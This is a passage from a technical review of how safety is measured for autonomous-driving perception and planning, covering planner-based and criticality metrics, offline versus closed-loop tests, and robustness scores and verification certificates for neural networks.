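The planner learned from about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories in nuScenes. It predicts what a human driver would do, which is usually but not necessarily safe. It divides the area around the car into squares 30 cm wide, and on new scenes the square it rated most probable was correct 19% of the time. On average, its best guess was 1.27 metres from the car's actual position. Philion and colleagues claim only that the planner is good enough to reflect which detections matter.

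In support of this, they deleted one object at a time and found that the objects that mattered most were plausible choices but not always the nearest. They also placed phantom objects at many points around the car, and those on its most likely path had the worst effect. In one leading detector's worst scene, a phantom object directly in front of the car led the planner to expect the car to stop instead of driving on.

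The researchers then selected 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed, and asked people on Amazon's crowdworking site which of two sets of detection errors in each scene was more dangerous. People sided with PKL in 79% of 730 responses.

The study covered only disagreements, so its result does not mean that PKL is right 79% of the time. The respondents were not experts, and some apparently misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", although the question was about detection errors. The result is good evidence that PKL matches lay intuition about danger better than the nuScenes score does.

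### Comparing the two metrics by injecting faults

In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared PKL with the criticality model, which two of them had designed. They ran the lidar detector SSN on randomly chosen moments from nuScenes and considered only cars. They combined the criticality model's weighted precision and recall into one number, as an F1 score does.

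They also created two sets of scenes with artificial faults. In one, they added up to three phantom cars per scene. In the other, they deleted up to three correct detections. If both metrics measure danger, they should rank the scenes in a similar order. The rank correlations were:

| | All scenes | Scenes with at most 4 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No injected faults | 0.32 (894 scenes) | 0.41 (224) |
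| Phantom cars added | 0.25 (923) | 0.20 (250) |
| Detections deleted | 0.33 (739) | 0.60 (114) |

The agreement between the criticality score and PKL is positive but mostly weak, reaching 0.60 only for missed cars in nearly empty scenes. For ordinary detector output, a good value on one metric is a poor predictor of the value on the other. The criticality score was at its maximum of 1 in more than a third of the scenes without injected faults, but PKL varied widely among scenes with that score.

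A further test added between one and five faults to each of 100 scenes. On average, both metrics gave worse scores as the number of faults rose. PKL was more sensitive to phantom cars, and the criticality score to missed ones. Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that the metrics indicate safety from different perspectives and that engineers should use them together.

However, all the faults were close to the car. The phantoms appeared at most 5 metres to either side, between 10 metres behind the car and 30 metres ahead of it. The researchers deleted objects within a radius that varied between 10 and 40 metres. The criticality model gives nearby objects high weights by definition, so its response is partly due to where the faults were placed. PKL has no such rule, but only a very poor planner would ignore a phantom car just in front of it. A more informative test would also place faults where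 they are harmless, such as behind a barrier, and check that the metrics hardly change.

The researchers also examined one scene in detail, in which the car turns right at an intersection while two others pass in front of it. They compared SSN with a second detector, PointPillars:

| | PointPillars: criticality score | PointPillars: PKL | SSN: criticality score | SSN: PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detections | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 3.67 |
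| One phantom car added | 0.63 | 20.74 | 0.85 | 5.17 |
| Nearest car deleted | 0.56 | 4.50 | 0.80 | 3.31 |

The metrics rank the detectors differently on the original detections. PointPillars reported two phantom cars almost directly in front of the vehicle. The criticality score fell because of them, but PKL stayed close to its ideal value of 0. A third phantom car then raised PKL to 20.74, probably because the three together changed the vehicle's plan.

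With SSN, deleting the nearest car improved PKL from 3.67 to 3.31. Presumably the deletion partly offset the effect of SSN's other errors on the plan. The plan did move closer to the ideal one, which is what PKL is meant to measure. But an engineer would not want to credit a detector for missing the nearest vehicle, since the next scene may not contain an error that compensates.

### Planner scores and average precision on nuScenes

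In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) computed PKL for all the detectors submitted to the nuScenes challenge. PKL's inventors, Philion and Fidler, took part in the study. The ranking by PKL had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by mAP across all submissions, but only 0.47 among the competitive ones, those with an mAP above 0.45.

Some of the difference is to be expected, because correlations usually drop when the range of quality narrows, even if the underlying relation is unchanged. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a buyer. Any metric can separate a good detector from a terrible one, but a buyer choosing among the best would often get a different answer from PKL than from mAP.

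The study also found that PKL depends heavily on the traffic. These are the results for one of the best detectors, called Noah:

| Scenes | PKL (lower is better) | mAP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Rain | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Night | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| At most 10 objects | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 121 to 130 objects | 3.11 | 0.66 |

At night, the detector found objects much less reliably, yet its PKL improved. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because night scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians, which makes planning easier. A stationary car also has a very low PKL, because the planned action is to stay still. In a crowded scene, PKL gets worse even when mAP does not.

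A developer can therefore use PKL to compare two detectors on the same scenes, but cannot conclude from a better value at night that the detector is safer in the dark. The same detector would also score better on a test set with more empty streets. This may be legitimate if the test set matches the operating domain, since errors on empty streets probably do cause fewer accidents, but it is misleading if the test set and the domain differ.

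PKL also gives odd results in extreme cases. Guo and colleagues surrounded the vehicle with phantom cars 3 metres away. The PKL was 199 with five phantoms and 179 with thirty, so adding 25 phantoms improved the score. They recommend giving the planner more information, such as the intended route, because without it the planner may be unable to predict whether the car will turn left or right at an intersection.

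### Combined safety scores

Regulators and managers may prefer a single number that also includes the harm a collision would do. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe such a score, which they had first presented in 2020. It starts from conventional measures of detection and tracking. If the detector missed an object with which the car might collide, a factor for the worst possible collision reduces the score:

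| Expected result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| Probable death | 0 |

In one example, a detector has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5/9, but one of the objects it misses is a cyclist on a collision course. (The researchers had raised the speeds in the recording to create the danger.) The safety score is 0, which is sensible, and precision could not reflect this danger because it doesn't count missed objects. However, the factors for minor and serious injuries come from dividing the range between 0 and 1 into levels, and no accident data support the ratio between them.

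The score also takes account of how well a box covers a nearby object. The usual overlap measure, shared area divided by combined area, treats boxes that are too small and too large alike. Suppose a lorry is 10 metres long. A box that omits the last 2 metres has an overlap of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, and a box that contains the whole lorry but is 2.5 metres too long has 10 ÷ 12.5 = 0.8. A car that trusts the short box could drive into the back of the lorry, whereas the long box only makes it keep more distance. A safety requirement could therefore demand that the box cover the object completely:

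Cover = shared area ÷ area of the real object = 1

The short box has a cover of 0.8 and fails, and the long one passes. Even a box around the entire street would have full cover, so the requirement also needs a limit on box size. Volk and colleagues intended to reduce the score of oversized boxes when the cover exceeds a threshold above 1. But by their definition the shared area can never exceed the object's area, so this part of the formula has no effect.

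Their results show that a safety score can differ greatly from the share of objects found. On a simulated country road, a detector with a recall of 0.14 received a safety score of 0.79, which the paper classifies as "very good". Volk and colleagues explain that the scene contained only two objects, one of them too distant to matter. If both were present throughout, missing only the distant one would have given a recall of 0.5. The detector must therefore have missed the nearby object most of the time as well, presumably before it was close enough to count as critical.

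*EPSM*, the newer metric whose intersection example shows F1 staying high before a crash, comes from the same research group at the University of Tübingen. It multiplies each object's criticality C by the severity I of a possible collision, and gives the worst errors extra weight. With w for these products and c for the criticalities, both starting with the worst case:

Object safety score = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) ÷ (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

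Suppose ten objects all have a criticality of 1, and the detector misses one with a severity of 0.8. If the nine detected objects add nothing to the numerator, the score is 1 − 12.8 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.54. With equal weights, it would be 0.92. The paper uses the extra weight because one dangerous miss can matter more than many good detections. That reason is convincing, but it would justify weights of 10 and 3 just as well as 16 and 4. The paper says only that its parameters come from large empirical studies, which it does not describe.

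The severities have a better foundation, since they come from statistical models of real accidents. For a pedestrian of age A whom a car hits at speed V, the probability of death is:

P(death) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(8.0941 − 0.0012 V² − 0.0525 A))

At 50 km/h, this gives about 3% for a 30-year-old and 29% for an 80-year-old, taking V in km/h. A similar formula gives the probability of serious injury. Converting these probabilities into severities still required a judgement. *EPSM* treats a collision as harmless to the pedestrian if the probability of serious injury is below 50%. For a 30-year-old at 40 km/h, the formula gives 49%, which few people would call harmless. However, the severity value rises smoothly up to the 50% limit, so it is more reasonable than the word "harmless" suggests.

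Both metrics translate the score into a verdict, and the verdicts differ:

| Score | Description in both papers | Volk and colleagues | *EPSM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Existing risk of serious harm | Bad | Very bad |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Low probability of minor injuries | Good | Bad |

On 4,995 frames from simulated accidents, *EPSM*'s average combined score for objects and lanes was 0.55, which is labelled "bad". Under the older labels, it would have been "good". The detections came from statistical models of sensors rather than real detectors. Their average recall was 0.95, so the contrast between the high recall and the mediocre safety score depends on the chosen weights as well as the errors.

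### Which objects are critical

All these scores depend on a decision about which objects the car needs to detect. The oldest common criterion is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. An object counts as critical if this time is below a threshold. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) reports published thresholds from 1 to 4 seconds. A car closing on another at 10 metres per second from 25 metres away has 2.5 seconds left, so the other car is critical under some of these thresholds but not others.

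Time to collision also fails in a common situation. If a car follows another at the same speed with a gap of 5 metres, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. The car in front then does not count as critical at any threshold, although overlooking it would be very dangerous.

Distance criteria avoid this failure. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules, defines the gap that a car needs in case the one ahead brakes hard. With v₁ for the speed of the following car, v₂ for that of the car ahead, ρ for the reaction time, a for the acceleration during that time, and b₁ and b₂ for the braking of the two cars:

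Gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b₁ − v₂² ÷ 2b₂

RSS's assumptions about reaction and braking have the same effect as a threshold, although Gamerdinger and colleagues count it as an advantage that RSS needs none. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². The following car needs a gap of about 28 metres if it is assumed to brake at 4 m/s², but only about 16.5 metres at 6 m/s², so the braking assumption determines whether a car 20 metres ahead is critical.

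An earlier review, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), identified what each application requires of a metric and judged the metrics against these requirements. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested them on 159 simulated accidents, checking whether each metric marked the vehicle about to collide as critical. They recommend combining several metrics and counting an object as critical if any of them does. They also suggest applying each metric from the other vehicle's point of view, since a car approaching from behind may be in danger of hitting a car with no danger ahead of it. Both changes mark more objects as critical, which improves results on a test of colliding vehicles, but a metric that marked every object would get the best result on such a test.

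Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, included harmless objects as well. Their dataset has about 5.5 million labelled objects, again from simulated traffic. Here precision is the share of objects marked as critical that have a critical label, and recall is the share of critical objects that the metric marks:

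| Metric | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| RSS | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| SACRED (safe distances for motorways) | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Time to accident | 0.08 | 0.97 |

The metrics differ widely in which objects they mark as critical. A safety score that uses time to collision would leave out 92% of the objects labelled critical, so a detector could miss them without penalty. Time to accident, which estimates the time from the start of an evasive manoeuvre to the collision, marks nearly every object as critical, so a recall score that uses it is almost the same as ordinary recall.

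It is less clear which metric is right, because the labels depend on how criticality is defined. Gamerdinger and colleagues acknowledge that no standard definition exists, and they built two sets of labels. The first marks an object as critical if it is critical by time to collision, RSS and a third metric. The second marks objects that could reach the car's future path. The published recall values cannot come from the first set alone, because every object marked critical in that set is also critical by time to collision, which would then have a recall of 1.

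The paper also proposes a new metric for pedestrians, who can stop or turn abruptly. It checks whether the car could enter the roughly circular area that the pedestrian could reach. Its F1 score for pedestrians was 0.57, compared with 0.39 for RSS, the best existing metric. But the path-based labels also use a circle around each pedestrian, which gave the new metric an advantage over metrics built on other ideas. Even so, it missed 55% of the pedestrians labelled critical.

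A random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees, reached an F1 score of 0.94 over all classes of object. (The abstract gives 0.96.) The researchers chose its decision threshold on the test data, so the score is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new data. More importantly, the model was trained and tested on the same kind of labels. The result shows that a program can reproduce those labels from an object's position, size and speed, which helps to label objects quickly and consistently, but it does not show whether the labels identify the objects that cause accidents.

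Better evidence for weights and thresholds would have to come from accidents, but ordinary accident records typically contain the time of day and the driver's age and omit the speeds and dimensions that criticality metrics need. The Tübingen group therefore used simulated accidents modelled on American crash reports. In these recordings, the vehicles follow the same paths regardless of the detector's output. To test whether missing a high-weight object leads to more collisions than missing a low-weight one, researchers have to let the detector's errors affect how the car drives.

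## Whether detection scores predict how a car drives

In an offline test, a detector processes recorded scenes, and its errors don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the detector's output to drive a car, usually in a simulator. If the detector misses a parked van, the car may hit it, or swerve late and end up somewhere the recording doesn't show. Closed-loop tests are slow, so *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) examines how well offline metrics predict their results. In that study, computing the offline metrics took about four minutes, while driving with a single detector took three days.

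### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier and colleagues trained eight designs of lidar detector and kept two versions of each, one after 36 hours of training and one after 72. They put each of the 16 detectors into the same car in the open-source simulator CARLA. A neural network called PlanT planned the car's path around the detected objects. The car got its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so the detector only had to find other road users. With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic.

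The researchers counted collisions and also computed CARLA's driving score, which is an average over all routes of:

Share of the route completed × penalty factor for collisions and traffic violations

The driving score mixes safety with progress. If hitting another car multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that hits another and then finishes the route scores 0.6, while a car that gets stuck halfway without hitting anything scores 0.5. The collision count is more useful for a safety argument, although a car that hardly moves will also have few collisions.

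Among the offline metrics were average precision and the nuScenes Detection Score:

nuScenes Detection Score = ½ × average precision + ½ × average quality of the correct boxes

Quality here covers position, size, heading and speed. A detector with an average precision of 0.6 and an average quality of 0.8 scores 0.7. In this study, the nuScenes score required the centre of a correct box to lie within 1 metre of the real centre, whereas ordinary average precision required an overlap of 70%.

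Two further metrics compared the path that the planner chose when given the true objects with the path it chose when given the detected ones. Average displacement is the mean distance between matching points on the two paths, and final displacement is the distance between their end points. The correlations, without their signs, were:

| Offline metric | With collisions | With driving score |
|---|---|---|
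| Average precision weighted by closeness | 0.955 | below 0.805 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average displacement of the path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Final displacement of the path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The 0.903 suggests that ordinary average precision is relevant to safety, even though it doesn't reflect whether a missed car is 5 or 60 metres away. That omission matters when two detectors make equally many errors but at different distances, and real detectors probably seldom differ in that way. Suppose one detector misses 5% of nearby cars and 30% of distant ones, and a weaker one misses 10% and 45%. Average precision still ranks them correctly, because the first is better at both ranges.

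The critics were still partly right. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation with collisions to 0.955, but lowered the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of their routes.

Average precision did worse in a second closed-loop comparison. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations with simulated collision rates of 0.699 for mean average precision, 0.806 for the nuScenes score and 0.925 for the paper's own metric. That metric averages the nuScenes score with a measure of whether each box, as seen from the car, fully covers the real object and places it no farther away than it is. This penalises a box that omits the near end of a lorry. As with other new metrics, the best result was reported by the metric's own designers.

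### Sample, planner and test scenes

Sixteen detectors are a small sample. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.903 would run from about 0.74 to 0.97. But two versions of one design tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so the effective sample is probably smaller. With eight independent detectors, the interval would be about 0.55 to 0.98. The difference between 0.907 and 0.903 is therefore meaningless, and even the lead over average displacement is uncertain.

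Every detector was paired with the same planner in the same simulator. The planner received only objects that the software had tracked for four frames in a row, so a phantom car that appeared in a single frame could not make it brake. In a car that reacts to every detection, false alarms would matter more, and the metrics might rank differently. Schreier and colleagues call the use of a single planner an important limitation.

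The researchers also did not test planning KL divergence, the metric of Philion and colleagues, which compares the probabilities a planner gives to different positions. Displacement measures only distance, so a path that shifts by 1 metre towards a cyclist has the same error as one that ends 1 metre farther along an empty lane. The weaker results for displacement therefore do not show that all planner-based metrics are weaker. They are still some evidence against such metrics, because the researchers computed the displacements with the same type of planner that drove the car, which should have been an advantage.

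A more serious limitation is that the detection metrics came from the closed-loop drives themselves, so they were not offline in the usual sense. Schreier and colleagues scored each detector on recordings of the situations it had got the car into, including the moments before its collisions. A developer who scores a detector on a fixed public dataset has no such recordings, and the correlation with collisions could well be lower.

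### Good and bad models together

The half-trained versions matter for another reason, which is that they probably widen the range of quality. A correlation across good and bad models can vanish among the good ones. Suppose six detectors drive the same routes:

| Detector | Average precision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 40 |
| B | 0.60 | 34 |
| C | 0.80 | 11 |
| D | 0.81 | 9 |
| E | 0.82 | 12 |
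| F | 0.83 | 10 |

The correlation between average precision and collisions is −0.97 across all six detectors, but exactly 0 among the four good ones, C, D, E and F. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. The four differ so little in average precision that chance and the location of their errors determine which has the fewest collisions. These influences are just as large for A and B, but there the difference in quality outweighs them.

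A developer can safely use average precision to reject A and B, but the metric doesn't help a buyer, who would never consider those two, choose among the other four. The same effect may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found much weaker agreement between planning KL divergence and mean average precision among the competitive nuScenes detectors than across all of them.

### Whole driving models

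Many newer systems use one trained network to turn sensor data into a planned path. The traditional offline metric is path error, the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. It penalises any departure from the human's choice. If the human steered around a parked van, a plan to stop behind it has a large path error, though stopping may be just as safe.

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores the consequences of a plan instead. It simulates the next four seconds, with all other traffic moving as it did in the recording, and computes:

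Score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. A safe and comfortable plan with a progress term of 0.8 scores 11/12, or about 0.92. A plan that causes a collision with another road user scores 0, regardless of its other terms.

To see whether this score predicts closed-loop driving, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, where other vehicles react to the car. For eight systems with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.90. For path error, they used seven systems and report a rank correlation of −0.36, which was not statistically significant. (A good error metric would come close to −1. The values printed in the paper actually give about −0.14, which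 does not change the conclusion.)

With only seven systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant, so the result does not prove that path error is useless. The two correlations also come from different sets of systems. Three systems appear in both, however, and allow a direct comparison:

| System | Path error (lower is better) | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
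|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 88.6 | 73.9 |

The NAVSIM score puts them in the right order, and path error puts them in exactly the wrong one.

Here too, restriction of range lowers the rank correlation, from 0.90 across all eight systems to 0.60 among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores. One of those five, SafeDrive, had the best results of all eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but ranked only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. This is doubtful, because they say the version of the driving score they used leaves out those penalties. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the systems that ranked above it in closed-loop driving.

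Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress was the best predictor of the driving score (0.83) and collision avoidance the worst (0.45). All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collision avoidance, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score, and the driving score also rewards progress. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters little, and neither the 0.45 nor the 0.90 is a correlation with collisions.

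NAVSIM had reported a larger test, with 151 planners in another simulator. Its score predicted closed-loop results better than a score based on distance from the human path, both overall and within each of five types of planner. Some of this agreement arose because the closed-loop score used similar terms. Shortening the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4 raised the correlation, which suggests that an offline score becomes less informative as the consequences of a car's own decisions build up.

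### Earlier steering studies

Researchers had found the problem years earlier in networks that only steer. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 such networks and tested them in CARLA at several stages of training. They discarded the half with the largest offline errors, so their correlations cover a restricted range of errors. Among the rest, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of successful trips was only 0.39. Two networks had similar offline errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

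The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test images also included those from two cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. A good driver's recordings mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. The side cameras show roughly the view from a car that has gone off course, so their images test whether the network can recover.

Codevilla and colleagues also found better metrics for ordinary recordings. One counts how often a network confuses left, right and straight ahead, and another counts steering errors that are large relative to the correct angle. Their correlations with successful trips were 0.65 and 0.64. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested both on 82 versions of a complete driving model, using the same 36 routes as Schreier and colleagues. The correlations with the driving score were 0.22 and 0.56. A new metric that gives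 more weight to errors where the model is uncertain reached 0.69. The NAVSIM score did worse than this new metric, and worse than in its developers' own test. This is a reason for caution about the 0.90, since Bench2Drive also runs in CARLA.

A dispute over lane keeping helps explain why results differ so much. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues tested two steering networks in 50 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and passed the closed-loop test if the car it steered stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. In every disagreement, the network passed offline and failed when it drove. They attributed this to small errors accumulating. A car that heads one degree off course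 drifts about 1.75 metres sideways over 100 metres, but in an offline test the next image still shows the road from the reference driver's position. An extended version of the study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), reached the same conclusion.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the experiment and objected to two parts of its design. The correct steering angles came from an autopilot that took a different line from the network being tested, so its images differed too. Averaging the error over a whole drive also hid large errors just before the car left its lane. The replication examined only the last three seconds before each failure and took the correct angle from the most similar labelled image. The two kinds of test then agreed in 94% and 100% of simulated scenarios,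 and in 83% and 86% of scenarios with a small physical car. With the original method, the offline test missed 11 of 18 failures for one network and 9 of 18 for the other.

The replication gives good evidence that large steering errors precede most failures. It does not show that an offline test would have predicted them, because Stocco and colleagues only knew which three seconds to examine after the car had driven off the road. Their images came from the network's own drives, as did the scenes in the detector study by Schreier and colleagues, and both studies found close agreement. The weaker correlations mostly come from recordings of someone else's driving, and Codevilla and colleagues strengthened their correlations by adding views from off the usual path. The studies differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that the choice of test scenes matters at least as much as the choice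 of metric.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this mismatch between the situations the expert encountered and those the model encounters as one of four reasons for disagreement. The others are that offline metrics often penalise valid alternatives, that recorded traffic does not react, and that closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and simulator. The survey recommends using at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

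### From a ranking to a failure rate

Even a perfect correlation would only help to rank systems. Suppose three detectors have average precisions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and collide 30, 20 and 10 times per 1,000 km. The correlation is −1, and it would still be −1 if they collided 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 times. A safety argument needs the actual collision rate, because an acceptance criterion limits how often the system may fail, however its competitors perform. *EPSM* likewise acknowledges that its offline metric cannot guarantee the safety of a vehicle.

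The known results come from detectors whose cars crash often enough for researchers to count the crashes, and the acceptable collision rate is far below any rate they observed. A developer who fitted a line through these results to predict collision rates from detection scores would have to extend it well beyond the data to reach an acceptable rate. The 36 routes in the detector study total about 54 km. If a car completed them all without a collision, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it collides less often than about once every 18 km.

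Longer simulations would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the simulated world. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that reported 60% transferability between virtual and physical tests. A simulator's collision rate is itself a proxy that developers have to check against crashes on real roads.

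## Robustness scores and certificates

A simulated drive tests a network only on the images along the route. Robustness, one of the four kinds of property Burton lists, concerns slightly altered versions of those images. Its usual metric is robust accuracy.

A perturbation is a change to an input, and the distance limit ε sets how large it may be. Researchers most often measure distance by the largest change to any single value in the image. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets a tester move every one of them up or down by as much as 8 steps. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network f gives the right answer y for every permitted version x′ of the image x:

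Robust accuracy = images with f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x ÷ all test images

Nobody can compute this by trying all the versions, because even a small photograph has far too many.

### Searches and proofs

Testers can bound a network's robust accuracy from above with a search and from below with certificates. A search looks for a permitted change to the original image that makes the network wrong. If it finds one, the image is not robust. If it finds none, a harmful change may still exist, so the share of images for which the search fails is an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters the output. Certified images are robust, but a program may fail to find a proof for some robust images, so the certified share is a lower limit.

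Suppose a tester has 100 images:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Right on the unaltered image | 90 |
| Right, and the search found no harmful change | 60 |
| Right, and certified | 45 |

True robust accuracy on these images lies between 45% and 60%. The tester found a harmful change for 30 of the 90 images and reached no verdict on 15. A better search for harmful changes can only lower the upper bound, and a better proof method can only raise the lower bound. A developer who reports 60% is giving the most favourable value the evidence allows, and a cautious safety argument would use 45%.

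Programs that issue certificates calculate with ranges instead of single values. For example, a tiny network might have one input x, which a perturbation can move anywhere between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is 1.5 minus their sum. A positive output means "pedestrian". Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so a simple range calculation puts the output between −0.5 and 1.5 and fails to prove that it is always positive.

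But the two neurons can never both be 1. The program can account for this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the neuron for −x is off, and if x is below 0, the neuron for x is off. The output is at least 0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof that it is always positive. However, each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best programs in the yearly competition use tighter bounds and fast graphics processors, but still combine bounds with splitting.

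### Scores that collapsed

In the late 2010s, researchers published many methods for making networks robust and often tested them with searches they had chosen themselves. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many of these defences had only made harmful changes harder to find, and that their scores fell sharply under stronger searches.

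Standardised tests followed. AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, combines several different searches and has no settings for a developer to tune. The public leaderboard RobustBench applies it to each network and, where somebody has found more failures with another search, ranks the network by that lower score. These are some of its results on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255:

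| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| A defence from 2019 | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| A defence from 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Training on altered images, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leading entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network with ordinary training is the most accurate of the five on unaltered images, but the search finds a harmful change to nearly every one. The two defences are barely more robust. Training on images that already contain harmful changes has remained effective, and later versions, helped by hundreds of millions of synthetic images, account for much of the progress since 2018. Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the best is 42.66%.

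Even a standard search such as AutoAttack can be too weak. It gave one network a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would have ranked first, but a search adapted to that network reduced the figure to 73.10%. Another network's figure fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The leading network's 73.71% has not fallen, either because the network is as robust as it appears or because nobody has yet adapted a good enough search to it.

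### What certificates cover

RobustBench includes one network with both a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy and an upper bound found by searching for attacks. The bounds are 32.24% and 32.64%, so the uncertainty is only 0.4 percentage points. However, the network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, so few people would want to use it.

Newer networks do better. Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

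| Distance limit | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The certified figures at 2/255 do not show whether the standard network or the wide one is more robust. The standard network has the higher figure, but if every image on which the program ran out of time were robust, it would reach 72.62% and the wide network 74.61%. The wide network's robustness may just be harder to prove.

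The 35.49% certified at 8/255 is less than half of the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench. The figures come from different networks, so they are not lower and upper limits for one system. A buyer may have to choose between a less accurate network with a guarantee and one with a high score that a better search could reduce.

Certificates for object detectors are at an early stage. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a much reduced version of YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A property holds if at least one box still finds the object, so the proof does not rule out phantom objects. The 66 out of 72 is not a robust accuracy, because the competition uses selected cases.

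A certificate also depends on the program that issues it. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result in the regular part of the competition and more than 3,000 correct ones. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect results, and an early prototype gave 955. (These counts include claims of a harmful change without a valid example.)

Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties of two image transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The higher count doesn't establish that ACT is better, because ACT got 7 of 72 properties wrong on a different benchmark. The transformer benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose a program that issues false proofs, because they removed most images with known harmful changes. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, so it may not hold for the network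 in a car, which rounds its numbers.

### Loss of confidence

Robust accuracy records only whether the answer becomes wrong. Among the metrics that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018 is one that records how much confidence the network loses. The tester applies a list of perturbations T₁ to Tₙ to each image, such as rotation, distortion and simple searches, and keeps the worst result. With c(x) for the confidence in the right class:

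Confidence loss = average over all images of the lowest value of c(Tᵢ(x)) − c(x)

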